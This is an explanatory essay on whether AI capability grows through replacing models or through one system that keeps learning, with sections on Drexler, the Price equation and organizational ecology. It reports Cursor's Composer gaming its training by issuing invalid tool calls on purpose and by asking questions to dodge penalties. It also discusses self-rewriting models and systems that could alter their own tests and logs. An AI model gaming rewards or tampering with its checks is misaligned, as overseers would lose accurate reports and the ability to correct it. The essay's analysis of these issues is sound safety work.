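# Replacing AI models or improving one lasting system: which drives capability, and which makes misalignment easier to correct

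## The two routes and how to tell them apart

An AI system can become more capable in two ways. Its developers can build a new model, compare it with the current one and switch to it, or a single system can stay in service and change itself as it works. Most commercial language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, improve in the first way. The second, usually called continual learning, is an active field of research, and early forms of it are already in products.

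The difference affects safety. When a system behaves in a way nobody wanted, someone has to notice the fault and then either fix it or switch to a system without it. How hard this is depends on how the system acquired the fault and whether an older version or model is still available.

### How developers make, release and replace a model

Current AI models are neural networks, large webs of simple units in which every connection has a number called a weight. The weights set how strongly one unit acts on the next, and together they determine what the model does. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer for lay readers, describes how training sets the weights. They start out random. A long first stage, called pretraining, adjusts them on an enormous body of text, and shorter stages then use human ratings of the model's answers to push its behaviour in the direction the developer wants.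 Further training of a finished model on narrower material is called fine-tuning. It can change all the weights, or it can leave them as they are and add small layers of new ones, a method known as low-rank adaptation that takes less compute.

The developer then stops training the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, summarizes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A frozen model doesn't learn from its users, so they get the same model that testers examined. To improve it, the developer collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and replaces the old one. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain), most providers release a new named version every few months.

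Developers freeze models partly because new training tends to overwrite what a network has already learned, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Another reason is that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that learned from every conversation.

A generation is a model that a company releases or adopts internally to replace an earlier one. A lineage is a chain of models in which each one took weights, training data or design from the one before. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that someone can restore.

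People seldom use a model on its own. It usually runs inside a scaffold, which is the code, tools and instructions that let it work as an agent that can run programs, edit files or search the web. When a chatbot remembers a user's name, it is normally looking the name up in a separate database, and the model's weights haven't changed.

Misalignment occurs when a system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a small example from Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI. Its coding model, Composer, works by issuing tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program. Training originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task,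 because a discarded example could not count against it. The engineers fixed this by scoring invalid calls as failures. The behaviour did little harm, but it is typical of larger worries about misalignment in that training rewarded something slightly different from what its designers intended.

### Three questions

In the replacement route, capability grows when people, or automated systems working for them, build new models, compare them with older ones and replace the older models with them. In the persistence route, capability grows when one system keeps running and accumulates changes to itself.

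An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates both routes with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. In one, users work with a fixed CodeBot for months, and then the developers train, test and release CodeBot v2. In the other, CodeBot's weights change slightly whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. By the sixth month, CodeBot has become a model that nobody chose and that differs from the one the evaluators passed.

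Real systems are often less tidy, and version names are a poor guide to them. Is a model that learns in use a new version after a million conversations, or after ten million? The essay finds no natural boundary. Three questions do better:

1. What carries over from the earlier state to the later one: weights, memory, code, or only the lessons that the makers drew?
2. Does the predecessor still exist after the change, whole, so that someone could run it beside the successor?
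3. Who decides that the change takes effect?

On the replacement route, the old model remains unchanged when the new one is ready, and someone other than the model decides which to use. On the persistence route, the running system itself changes. Its earlier state is lost unless someone saved a checkpoint, and the change takes effect without outside approval.

A replacement may share anything from a training recipe to nearly every weight with the model before it, so what carries over cannot by itself distinguish the two routes. It still matters, because whatever carries over can bring a fault with it. The answers may also differ for different parts of one system. For example, a developer can replace the model inside an agent but keep the agent's memory. When the answers for a single part conflict, the case is mixed, and labeling it as one route or the other would hide that.

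### Drexler's contrast

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1966 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better ones and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Much of the later writing on AI risk described a single agent that repeatedly rewrites itself until it surpasses its makers. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the first full statement of the alternative, parts of which had circulated since 2016.

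Drexler describes AI research as a set of loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and laying out chips. None of them requires universal competence. If AI can incrementally automate any human task, Drexler argues, it can in time automate the research tasks that people still do, and each round of automation yields better tools for the next. In this process "stable systems build stable systems", and there is "no locus of activity that corresponds to recursive 'self' improvement".

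This rests on a distinction between learning and competence. The two usually go together in people, but an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate them. Each released version can stay fixed while learning happens elsewhere, using the pooled experience of many copies. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, learn from millions of miles of driving a day. Drexler sees several advantages in this separation. A translation program doesn't need the machinery for building translation programs, development can use far more computing power than any single use would justify, and people can test a fixed product at length before release.

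Drexler does not think a self-improving agent would be simpler. Drawing a boundary around the whole research process does not simplify what is inside it, and requiring everything to fit into one autonomous agent makes the engineering harder. Anyone close to building such an agent would also already have tools that speed up ordinary research, and would have every reason to use them for that first. Drexler therefore sees self-transforming agents as possible products of advanced AI development rather than the way to achieve it.

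The argument about how research can build on itself is strong and has held up over time. The argument about incentives is weaker. It assumes that central learning followed by an upgrade gives customers most of what on-the-spot learning would, and customers may disagree. For example, a frozen CodeBot repeats the same mistake on a team's code even after a hundred corrections. Drexler partly concedes this point by allowing for "adaptive, upgradable" agents among the services on offer.

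Drexler's contrast also combines where improvement takes place with whether the improving system is an agent with aims in the world, though the two can vary independently. Only the first separates the two routes. Teams of autonomous agents could do all the research on the replacement route, and a simple autocomplete program could be on the persistence route. In Drexler's picture, the models are replaced, but the laboratory and its code, data and tests persist and accumulate.

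### Four levels of learning in use

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes three mechanisms of continual learning, which differ in how much of a deployed system can change and for how long. It compares them with a frozen system, which has none of these mechanisms. The paper uses "session" to mean a stretch of interaction within one context window, the span of text a model can take into account at once.

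| Level | What changes in use | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last |
| In-context | The text that builds up in the current session | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions, while the entry remains in the store |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the way the system's parts connect | Across sessions, until a later change overwrites it or someone restores a checkpoint |

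Let z be the system's internal state at a given turn of a given session, including its weights, its memories and the conversation so far. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). At the frozen level, z keeps its starting value, so the distribution depends only on x, and the same question has the same distribution of possible answers for every user at any time. At the other levels, z changes with experience. Two copies that were identical at release can come to behave differently because they interacted with different people, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to test whole sequences of behaviour over time.

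Only the storage-based and parameter-based levels can put a system on the persistence route, because in-context learning vanishes when the session ends. A model that adapts within a conversation but keeps the same weights and carries no memory forward still counts as frozen here. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning by users and new releases by providers, because neither is continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. Sorting changes by who adopts them would exclude almost exactly the same cases.

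Sources define "continual learning" differently. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* applies the term to any agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment, and lists five places where those updates can occur: weights, context window, memory banks, scaffold and tools. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes in weights, on the grounds that people can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. The choice of definition matters little as long as a writer states where the change occurs, since the location greatly affects how reliably people can remove it.

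Parameter-based learning remains rare. In December 2025, the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues still treated "trained once and frozen" as normal for a language model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, before describing an exception.

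### Hard cases

When a developer fine-tunes a new model from the same base as the last one, this counts as replacement, even though almost everything carries over. With low-rank adaptation, for example, the base weights are identical and only the small added layers differ. It is replacement because the old model still exists as a file, and the developer can run the two side by side on the same tests and choose between them. However, a fault in the shared base will probably appear in both models.

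A frozen model with a growing memory file is harder to classify. Coding agents keep notes for themselves in text files with names like CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md, which *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* treats as an early form of continual learning. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can add a line to the file without anyone's approval, and the next session begins with that line in view. The earlier text is lost unless the user keeps old copies. The memory is therefore on the persistence route and the model is on the replacement route, and they change on different schedules. When the developer releases a new model, the user can point it at the same file, and the old model's notes will then influence what the new model does.

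This case is fairly mild because a person can open the file and read it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a later essay in the same series, distinguishes legible updates from inscrutable ones. It also distinguishes bounded updates, which can change a system only to a limited degree from the state that evaluators tested, from unbounded ones. A short text file is about as legible and bounded as a lasting change can be. It is also very easy to copy, and several agents can share one.

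Cursor's two models, Tab and Composer, are the best test of the definitions because the company updates them several times a day from the behaviour of its own users. Tab, the older model, predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. When Jackson and colleagues described it, rolling out a new checkpoint and gathering the data for the next training step took an hour and a half to two hours. Composer's cycle takes about five hours. In that time, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights, and deploys the result if tests show that nothing has got significantly worse. In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

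By the three questions, this is replacement with extremely short generations, though to a user it looks like one model that keeps learning. Wilf-Townsend mentions Tab among the industry's ways around the lack of continual learning. Nearly everything carries over from one checkpoint to the next, but the earlier checkpoint still exists when the new one is ready. The company adopts the new one only after a test, whereas CodeBot's continual version has no such test.

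The value of the gate before deployment depends on what its tests look for. At one stage, Composer had begun asking users clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring, rather than the tests before deployment, with catching this. A deployment decision made every five hours from a benchmark score still comes from outside the model, but it is a limited check.

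The next case is still a forecast. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies may keep their strongest continual learners inside the firm to work on the hardest research problems, and release frequent snapshots that have passed safety tests. Customers would see only replacement, with the company deciding to replace each fixed model with a tested successor. Inside the firm, a single system would carry forward what it had learned, and its states between snapshots would survive only if someone chose to save them. An account based only on the company's product releases would miss the system in which the capability, and perhaps the misalignment, had built up.

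Fan and colleagues describe a case that partly fits each definition. They gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics, and let it run itself a limited number of times. They blocked all ordinary training, so the model had to diagnose its failures and choose new values for the weights by reasoning alone. In the main series of sessions, the software around the model tested each finished edit once on practice problems that the model could not read during that session. The model then either submitted the edit or withdrew it. It withdrew five edits over eight sessions. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

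The model rewrites itself and decides whether to adopt each edit, but every session starts again from the original weights, which are kept unchanged. The edit from the eighth session therefore doesn't build on the edit from the second. It is a separate rewrite of the same original weights, and it then replaces the model in use. Because the weights accumulate no changes from one session to the next, this system only partly follows the persistence route. It would follow it fully if each session began from the last accepted edit.

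### Whether it is still the same system

Nobody agrees on what makes an AI system the same over time, so it would be a bad idea to define persistence as keeping the same system and replacement as switching to another.

In the Ship of Theseus puzzle, the owners of a ship replace its planks one at a time until none of the originals is left. Whether it is still the same ship depends on which kind of continuity counts, whether of material, form, function or path through space. Software has usually avoided the puzzle because, as Perrier (2026) observes in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, external records such as source control, deployment records and institutional paperwork establish its persistence. Strong self-modification threatens this, since a system that can edit its evaluators and its model of itself starts to change the means by which anyone would recognise it as the same system.

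Perrier expresses the worry in algebra. Let U be the operation that updates the system, D the one that tells its states apart, and R the one by which it represents itself. Let P pick out the features that count as being this system. P survives updating if UP = PU, meaning that updating and picking out the features give the same result in either order. Identity is unconditional only if some non-trivial P passes this test for all three operations. If updates alter D, and R depends on D, they generally alter R too, and most candidates for P fail. Identity then holds only relative to a frame that somebody has chosen. This is a formal picture, not a finding about any running system, but it shows why more detail about the machinery may not end the dispute.

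Proposed criteria for when a system remains the same system conflict in practice. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) holds that a system persists only if it remains of the same kind, with the same profile and levels of trustworthiness. An agent whose reliability improves through learning would then become a different system, even though nobody replaced it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) considers five things that a model's "I" might refer to: its weights, the running instance, the model family, a goal, or a set of preferences. If the system is its weights, each of Cursor's updates creates a new system, but if it is the model family, which includes successors, even a wholly new generation is still the same system.

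The three questions can be answered without settling any of this. One can compare the old and new model files to see what carried over, try to load the old one to see whether it still exists, and read a log to learn who approved the switch. Similarly, philosophers who disagree about whether the ship of Theseus survives can still agree on which planks are new and who ordered them.

They do depend on the records, however, so Perrier's worry matters in practice. The answers are only as reliable as the parts of the arrangement that the system cannot alter. Designs in which coding agents rewrite themselves and archive their variants leave the benchmarks fixed, and Fan and colleagues kept the reserved problems and the test software out of their model's reach. If a system could rewrite its tests and logs as well as its weights, an outsider could no longer rely on the record alone to answer "who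 decided?"

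## Measuring how much of a gain comes from selection

The three questions classify one change at a time, but over a year the models people use improve through many changes. Some of the gain comes from people moving to better models, and some from the models being replaced by better successors or improving themselves. Biologists face the same problem of separating sources of change when a trait shifts in a population. In 1970, George Price published a general way to split such a shift into its sources.

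### The Price equation

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation from a few definitions. In a population of models numbered i = 1, 2 and so on, model i has a share qᵢ of the population, such as its share of all requests, and a trait value zᵢ, such as its score on a test. Later, the population consists of successors, and those descended from model i have a combined share qᵢ′ and an average trait value zᵢ′.

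The relative fitness of model i is its later share divided by its earlier one, wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ. A model whose line doubles its share has a fitness of 2. Both sets of shares add up to one, so relative fitness averages one across the population. Let Δzᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ be the change in z from model i to its successors.

The later mean is Σqᵢ′zᵢ′, which is the same as Σqᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ). Subtracting the earlier mean, Σqᵢzᵢ, gives the change in the mean:

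Δz̄ = (Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σqᵢzᵢ) + ΣqᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The part in brackets is the average of w times z, minus the average of z. Since w averages one, this equals the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is the covariance of w and z. With E for the average over the starting population, the result is the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when higher-scoring models gain share. The other part, the transmission term, is the average change from parent to offspring, with more weight given to successful parents.

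The equation is an identity, true of any two populations with a map between them. Critics have therefore likened it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side, and Gardner replies that someone learning the game needs to know exactly that. The identity is useful for measuring a past gain because its two terms must add up to the gain that occurred. It can't forecast anything by itself, since it doesn't supply the fitnesses or the changes.

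### A worked example

Models A and B start with equal shares. B is better and gains users at A's expense, and both makers bring out a successor.

| | A | B | Population mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Starting score | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Relative fitness | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Later share | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Successor's score | 45 | 63 | 58.5 |

The mean score rises by 8.5 points, 5 from selection and 3.5 from transmission. The selection term is the average product of each model's distance from the mean fitness and its distance from the mean score: 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 5. The transmission term is the sum of the successors' improvements, each weighted by its parent's share and fitness: 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 3.5.

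The two terms can also have opposite signs. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) notes that this is common in biology. If each successor had scored 3 points below its parent, selection would still have added 5 points, but transmission would have subtracted 3, and the mean would have risen by only 2.

Even with complete data, the gain can be split in more than one way. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives a second version of the equation, Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz), which measures selection on the successors' scores and leaves fitness out of the transmission term. For A and B, it gives 4.5 points of selection and 4 of transmission, instead of 5 and 3.5. The two versions differ because A improved more than B while losing share. If users had switched but no successors had appeared, the mean would have risen by 5 points.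 If successors had appeared but nobody had switched, it would have risen by 4. These add up to 9, half a point more than the actual gain. The first version subtracts that half point from transmission, and the second subtracts it from selection.

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, traces this split to the ordinary rule for the change in a product. Demographers use the same arithmetic to divide a difference in death rates into differences in age structure and in mortality at each age, and economists use a related method to account for productivity growth among firms. Frank stresses that such a split only describes a change, and that it becomes a claim about causes once someone specifies what would have stayed the same in the alternative case. That is a strong assumption for AI models, because B's extra users may have paid for the training of B's successor, in which case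 some of the "transmission" would not have happened without the selection.

### Why a single lasting system has no selection term

Suppose the population is one system that keeps learning, like the continually updated CodeBot. Its share is 1 at both the start and the end, so its relative fitness is 1. Because relative fitness doesn't vary, the selection term, its covariance with score, is zero. If the system's score rises from 50 to 58.5, all 8.5 points fall in the transmission term. The system's popularity doesn't change this, because there is no other member to take share from.

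This zero comes from counting the population as one system, so we can't use it to tell how the system improved. A company that sells one frozen model and replaces it every six months also has a population of one, so its selection term is zero too. In the worked example, A's successor might be A after months of changing itself, or a new model that engineers built, compared with A and adopted. Either way, its 5-point improvement is counted in the transmission term.

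So the selection and transmission terms do not measure the replacement and persistence routes, respectively. Transmission includes both self-modification and redesign by others. To separate them, one has to check, for each parent and successor, whether the old model survived the change and who decided on it. Selection can also occur within the persistence route. If a company ran a hundred copies of CodeBot, let each learn from different customers and then shut down the worst, the selection term would be positive even though every surviving copy had stayed on the persistence route.

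### Choosing the boundary

Gardner distinguishes the unit of selection (the things that succeed or fail) from the arena (the population in which they do so). Anyone applying the equation has to choose both, and the answer can depend heavily on the choice.

Suppose a system that scores 50 makes ten variants of itself, which average 51, then tests them and keeps the best, which scores 58. If we treat the whole system as the unit, a single system has modified itself, and the entire 8-point gain is transmission. If we treat the variants as the units, only the step from 50 to 51 is transmission. The surviving variant has a relative fitness of 10 and the other nine have 0, so the covariance between relative fitness and score is 58 − 51 = 7, and selection accounts for 7 of the 8 points.

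Both accounts are correct, and Frank's 2012 paper explains how they fit together. Any unit may itself be a group, and the change in that group's average can also be split into selection and transmission among its members. The split can be repeated at each lower level that has records. The transmission term at one level may therefore include much selection at the level below.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call this case agent-directed evolution and compare it mathematically with Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution. Under Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour is fixed and only the share of the population with each behaviour changes. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Under agent-directed evolution, each individual generates several variants of itself, keeps the best for further learning and decides how many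 to try. In their model, more variants always speed up adaptation, though on hard problems the benefit levels off. But if the system's internal test for choosing the best variant rewards the wrong thing, more variants only bring the system to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection among whole systems, based on real results, can eventually correct this, but perhaps slowly. Selection within a system and selection among systems can therefore use different tests, and a system may do well on one while failing the other.

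*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats selection as occurring only between whole model lineages, each with a model that is frozen during evaluation. It calls the adjustment of weights within a training run "developmental optimisation", comparable to an organism growing up. This convention is sensible for models that appear every few months, but it works less well for Cursor's Composer, which gets new weights every five hours. Each decision to reject a worse checkpoint counts as selection if the units are checkpoints, but a year of such decisions counts as transmission if the unit is the named product.

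### Fisher's theorem and directed redesign

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. It says that natural selection raises a population's fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. A simple version follows from the Price equation if the trait is fitness itself. Let fᵢ be the factor by which model i's use grows, and f̄ its mean. The selection term then becomes the variance of f divided by f̄:

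Δf̄ = Var(f)/f̄ + transmission

If successors have exactly the same fitness as their parents, the transmission term is zero. Mean fitness then cannot fall, because a variance cannot be negative. With growth factors of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.25. After one round, B makes up three quarters of the population and the mean growth factor is 1.25, as the formula predicts.

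For decades biologists read Fisher's theorem as a claim about the total change in mean fitness, and kept finding exceptions. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, credits Price and the mathematician Warren Ewens with recovering that Fisher meant only the part of the change due to selection, with the environment held constant. Fisher expected the rest of the change to be mostly negative, because competitors improve too. Similarly, a frozen model could easily lose users when a rival releases something better, even though its weights and test scores stay the same.

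Directed redesign breaks the condition more thoroughly. Genetic mutations are mostly small and random, so the transmission term is often minor over one generation. A developer, or an AI system working for one, changes a successor on purpose and can change nearly everything in a single generation. The transmission term may then be larger than the selection term, and it may be positive or negative. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) presents a model in which mean fitness need not rise.

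The theorem also concerns fitness, which is not the same as capability. Selection raises test scores only to the extent that high-scoring models gain share. If customers mostly choose models by price, the covariance between fitness and score could be close to zero or negative.

### The data a real split would need

*Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) lists four things the Price equation requires: an ancestor population, a descendant population, a trait value for every member of both, and a map that assigns each descendant to an ancestor. Applying the equation to AI models therefore requires usage figures at two dates, scores on the same tests, and a record of which earlier model each later one descends from.

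The usage figures depend on whether success means share of requests, revenue, computing power or number of derived models, and each would give a different fitness. The scores need to come from models running in the same scaffold. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a test can isolate the gain from new weights only if everything around the model stays the same.

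Establishing the pedigree is probably the hardest part. Companies often don't disclose which base a model came from, and a model trained partly on another's output has more than one parent. Frank's 2012 paper handles multiple parents by assigning each ancestor a fraction of the descendant. It also describes an extension for newcomers with no ancestor in the population. If a newcomer scoring 70 took a fifth of all use in the worked example, the total gain would be 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × (70 − 50) = 10.8 points, of which 4 would count as neither selection nor transmission. Public records also leave out the candidates that a company trained and discarded, so an outside observer would mistake selection inside the company for transmission.

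### Estimates for models and scaffolds

The published estimates only separate the model's contribution from that of the scaffold around it. They compare finished systems whose weights stay fixed during the test, so they can show which part of an agent matters most but not how much a lasting system gains by changing itself.

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) has the most careful split so far between the effects of the model and the scaffold. It uses public results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. Bulut treats an agent's ability as the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and an effect of the particular pair, and estimates how much of the variation in ability each explains.

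| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, the 35 that cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 98 that cross | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified appear in only one scaffold, so the model's effect can't be separated from the scaffold's. The "crossing" rows include only models tested in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds tested with at least two models. Even in those rows, the model's share on SWE-bench could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 93%. On Terminal-Bench, Bulut could check the model effects against runs in a single standard scaffold, and found a correlation of 0.95. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which introduced the additive split that Bulut tests, found 0.974 in a similar comparison.

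In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) report an even smaller role for the scaffold. They ran three models in two scaffolds more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks. The base model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5%, and much of the rest was due to the tasks. But two scaffolds are a narrow sample, and both were fairly basic.

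Scaffolds also had large effects in other experiments. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) changed only the scaffold around one Anthropic model and moved its accuracy on a test of general assistant tasks by as much as 28 percentage points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the results contradicted this. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote scaffolds for a fixed model on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. On one platform, scaffolds written by stronger models raised the fixed model's score by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.17 for scaffolds it wrote itself.

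These findings are compatible with Bulut's, because the scaffold's share of the variation depends on how much the systems in the sample differ. The SWE-bench runs span almost three years of models, with success rates from 0.4% to 79.2%, so even a large scaffold effect is a small share of the total. The benchmark also matters. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and finds values from 0.151 on a web-browsing test to 0.852 on a test of reproducing published research. Even so, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) concludes from a case study of the research-reproduction test that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable", because the scaffold limits which solutions a model can attempt.

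Variation between systems is also different from gain over time. If every developer adopted the same scaffold improvement in the same month, all scores would rise, but the scaffold's share of the variation would not. Bulut's analysis groups all versions of a scaffold under one name, so part of a scaffold's own progress is counted in the pair effect. Running old and new models in old and new scaffolds would measure their contributions directly. Suppose the old model scores 40 in the old scaffold, the new model alone raises this to 55, the new scaffold alone raises it to 46, and both together raise it to 65. The model then contributes 15 of the 25 points if it changes first, or 19 if the scaffold does.

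### Estimates for further training of the same base

A developer can also replace a model with a further-trained version of itself. The best-documented case is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely base. Epoch estimated how scores rise with the computing power spent on pretraining. By that estimate, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining to match o1 on a test of graduate-level science questions.

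For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the central estimate was about a tenfold gain, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold. Roughly half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think longer when answering. Epoch AI calls the figures highly uncertain, partly because it had to assume which model was built on which.

A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, found a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. But developers changed several things in those months, including how much computing power models used to answer, so the analysis doesn't show that reasoning training caused all of the acceleration.

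Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, tried to split the gains over time into base capability and reasoning. They used data on 15 leading models from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes human experts. Their formula multiplies base capability by a reasoning factor, and each follows its own curve over release dates. The results give little support for this particular split, because a single curve fit the data with much smaller error, although the two fits were not strictly comparable.

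Because the factors multiply, each one's percentage share of the gain is also ambiguous. If the base doubles and the reasoning factor triples, capability grows from 1 to 6. The base accounts for 1 of the 5 added units if it changes first and 3 if it changes last. On a logarithmic scale, the base's share is 39% in either order.

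## What the study of organizations found about replacement and adaptation

Sociologists and economists have long asked a similar question about firms. If a country's airlines or newspapers look very different after thirty years, the old ones may have changed, or they may have closed and been replaced by new ones. Records show when firms opened, reorganized and closed, so researchers can test the two explanations on whole industries. The data on AI models do not yet allow such a test.

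### Organizational ecology

In the 1970s most writers on organizations assumed that managers adapt them by looking out for threats and opportunities, choosing a strategy and adjusting the organization to suit. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued instead that organizations are subject to strong inertia, so competition and selection among many of them explain more than the decisions of any one. Their approach became known as organizational ecology. According to *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990), its main tenet in its classical form is that existing organizations find it hard to change, so a population of them changes mostly through births and deaths.

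Hannan and Freeman listed obstacles to change inside and outside the organization. Machinery and specialized staff are hard to repurpose, leaders get incomplete information about their own departments, and any reorganization takes resources from someone who will resist. Organizations also rule out some options because of their agreed ways of working. Few research universities, for example, would respond to falling enrolment by giving up teaching. Outside the organization, laws and licences make it hard to enter or leave a line of business, and information about a market costs most when the market is unstable. Even flexible and well-informed managers might not adapt successfully as a group, because a strategy that would save one firm may fail if all its competitors adopt it.

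The paper argued that nobody had good reason to attribute most of the variety among organizations to adaptation, though it did not deny that organizations adapt. It offered no data for this argument (AcaWiki's online summary, *The population ecology of organizations*), and the tests came later.

What counts as selection depends on the unit, as with Composer's checkpoints, and Hannan and Freeman acknowledge this in a footnote to their 1977 paper. Their unit was the whole organization. Replacement in this sense means that an organization closes and its structure and lines of authority end, but its people and equipment can move elsewhere. Singh and Lumsden note that new organizations may form from the resources freed by a failure.

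### Why selection might favour resistance to change

In a second paper, from 1984, Hannan and Freeman argued that inertia could itself be a result of selection. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, set out the argument before testing it. It begins with the claim that formal organizations can perform more reliably than looser groups and can better account for what they did. Customers, investors and members may value reliability and accountability above efficiency. For example, Eastern Air Lines guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle, and in June 1961 it provided an extra aircraft for one person. The publicity more than made up for the loss on the flight. Accountability matters most where the risks are high. A hospital may need to show that its doctors followed accepted procedure even more than it needs every patient to recover fully.

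The next premise is that an organization can be reliable and accountable only if its structure is reproducible, meaning that it stays much the same from day to day. This is the most doubtful step, because reliable outcomes sometimes require a change of procedure. A hospital that never updated its treatments would have a reproducible structure but increasingly bad results. The premise is more convincing for accountability, since a decision is easier to explain when the rules haven't changed recently.

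The last premise is that whatever makes a structure reproducible also makes it resist change. Formal goals and standard routines keep an organization stable and give its members a stake in keeping things as they are. If all three premises hold, selection for reliability and accountability also favors inertia as a by-product.

In this theory, an organization has high inertia if it reorganizes much more slowly than its surroundings change, so a firm that restructures every year could still count as inert in a market that changes every month. The theory applies mainly to what Hannan and Freeman called the core of an organization: its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and marketing strategy. Joint ventures and mergers with similar firms belong to the periphery, where change should be easier and safer.

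This predicts that core changes should become rarer as organizations grow older and larger, and that a core change should raise the risk of failure because it interrupts reliable performance. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002) later derived that more significant changes raise this risk more, and that the risk keeps rising for as long as the reorganization lasts.

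### What happened to organizations that changed

Kelly and Amburgey tested the theory on 136 US airlines between 1962 and 1985. In October 1978, the government gave up control over which airlines could enter the market and what they could charge. The study followed four core changes: broadening the mix of passengers, mail, parcels and freight, narrowing it, diversifying into other businesses, and selling them off. Sixty-two airlines failed, counting those that merged into a new owner. None of the four changes had a statistically significant effect on the risk of failure, even when airlines acquired by other companies were left out.

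Earlier tests, as Kelly and Amburgey report them, had given mixed results.

| Population | Core changes tested | Changes that raised the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary organizations | 4 | 2 (service area and sponsor) |
| Savings and loan associations in California | 8 | 3 |
| US airlines | 4 | 0 |

Five of sixteen changes raised the risk, which is poor support for a general rule that core change is dangerous, but not good evidence that core change is safe either. The airlines sold off other businesses only ten times in 23 years. That change had the largest estimated increase in risk of the four, but the estimate was only 1.3 times its standard error, so the data could hardly show whether such a change is dangerous.

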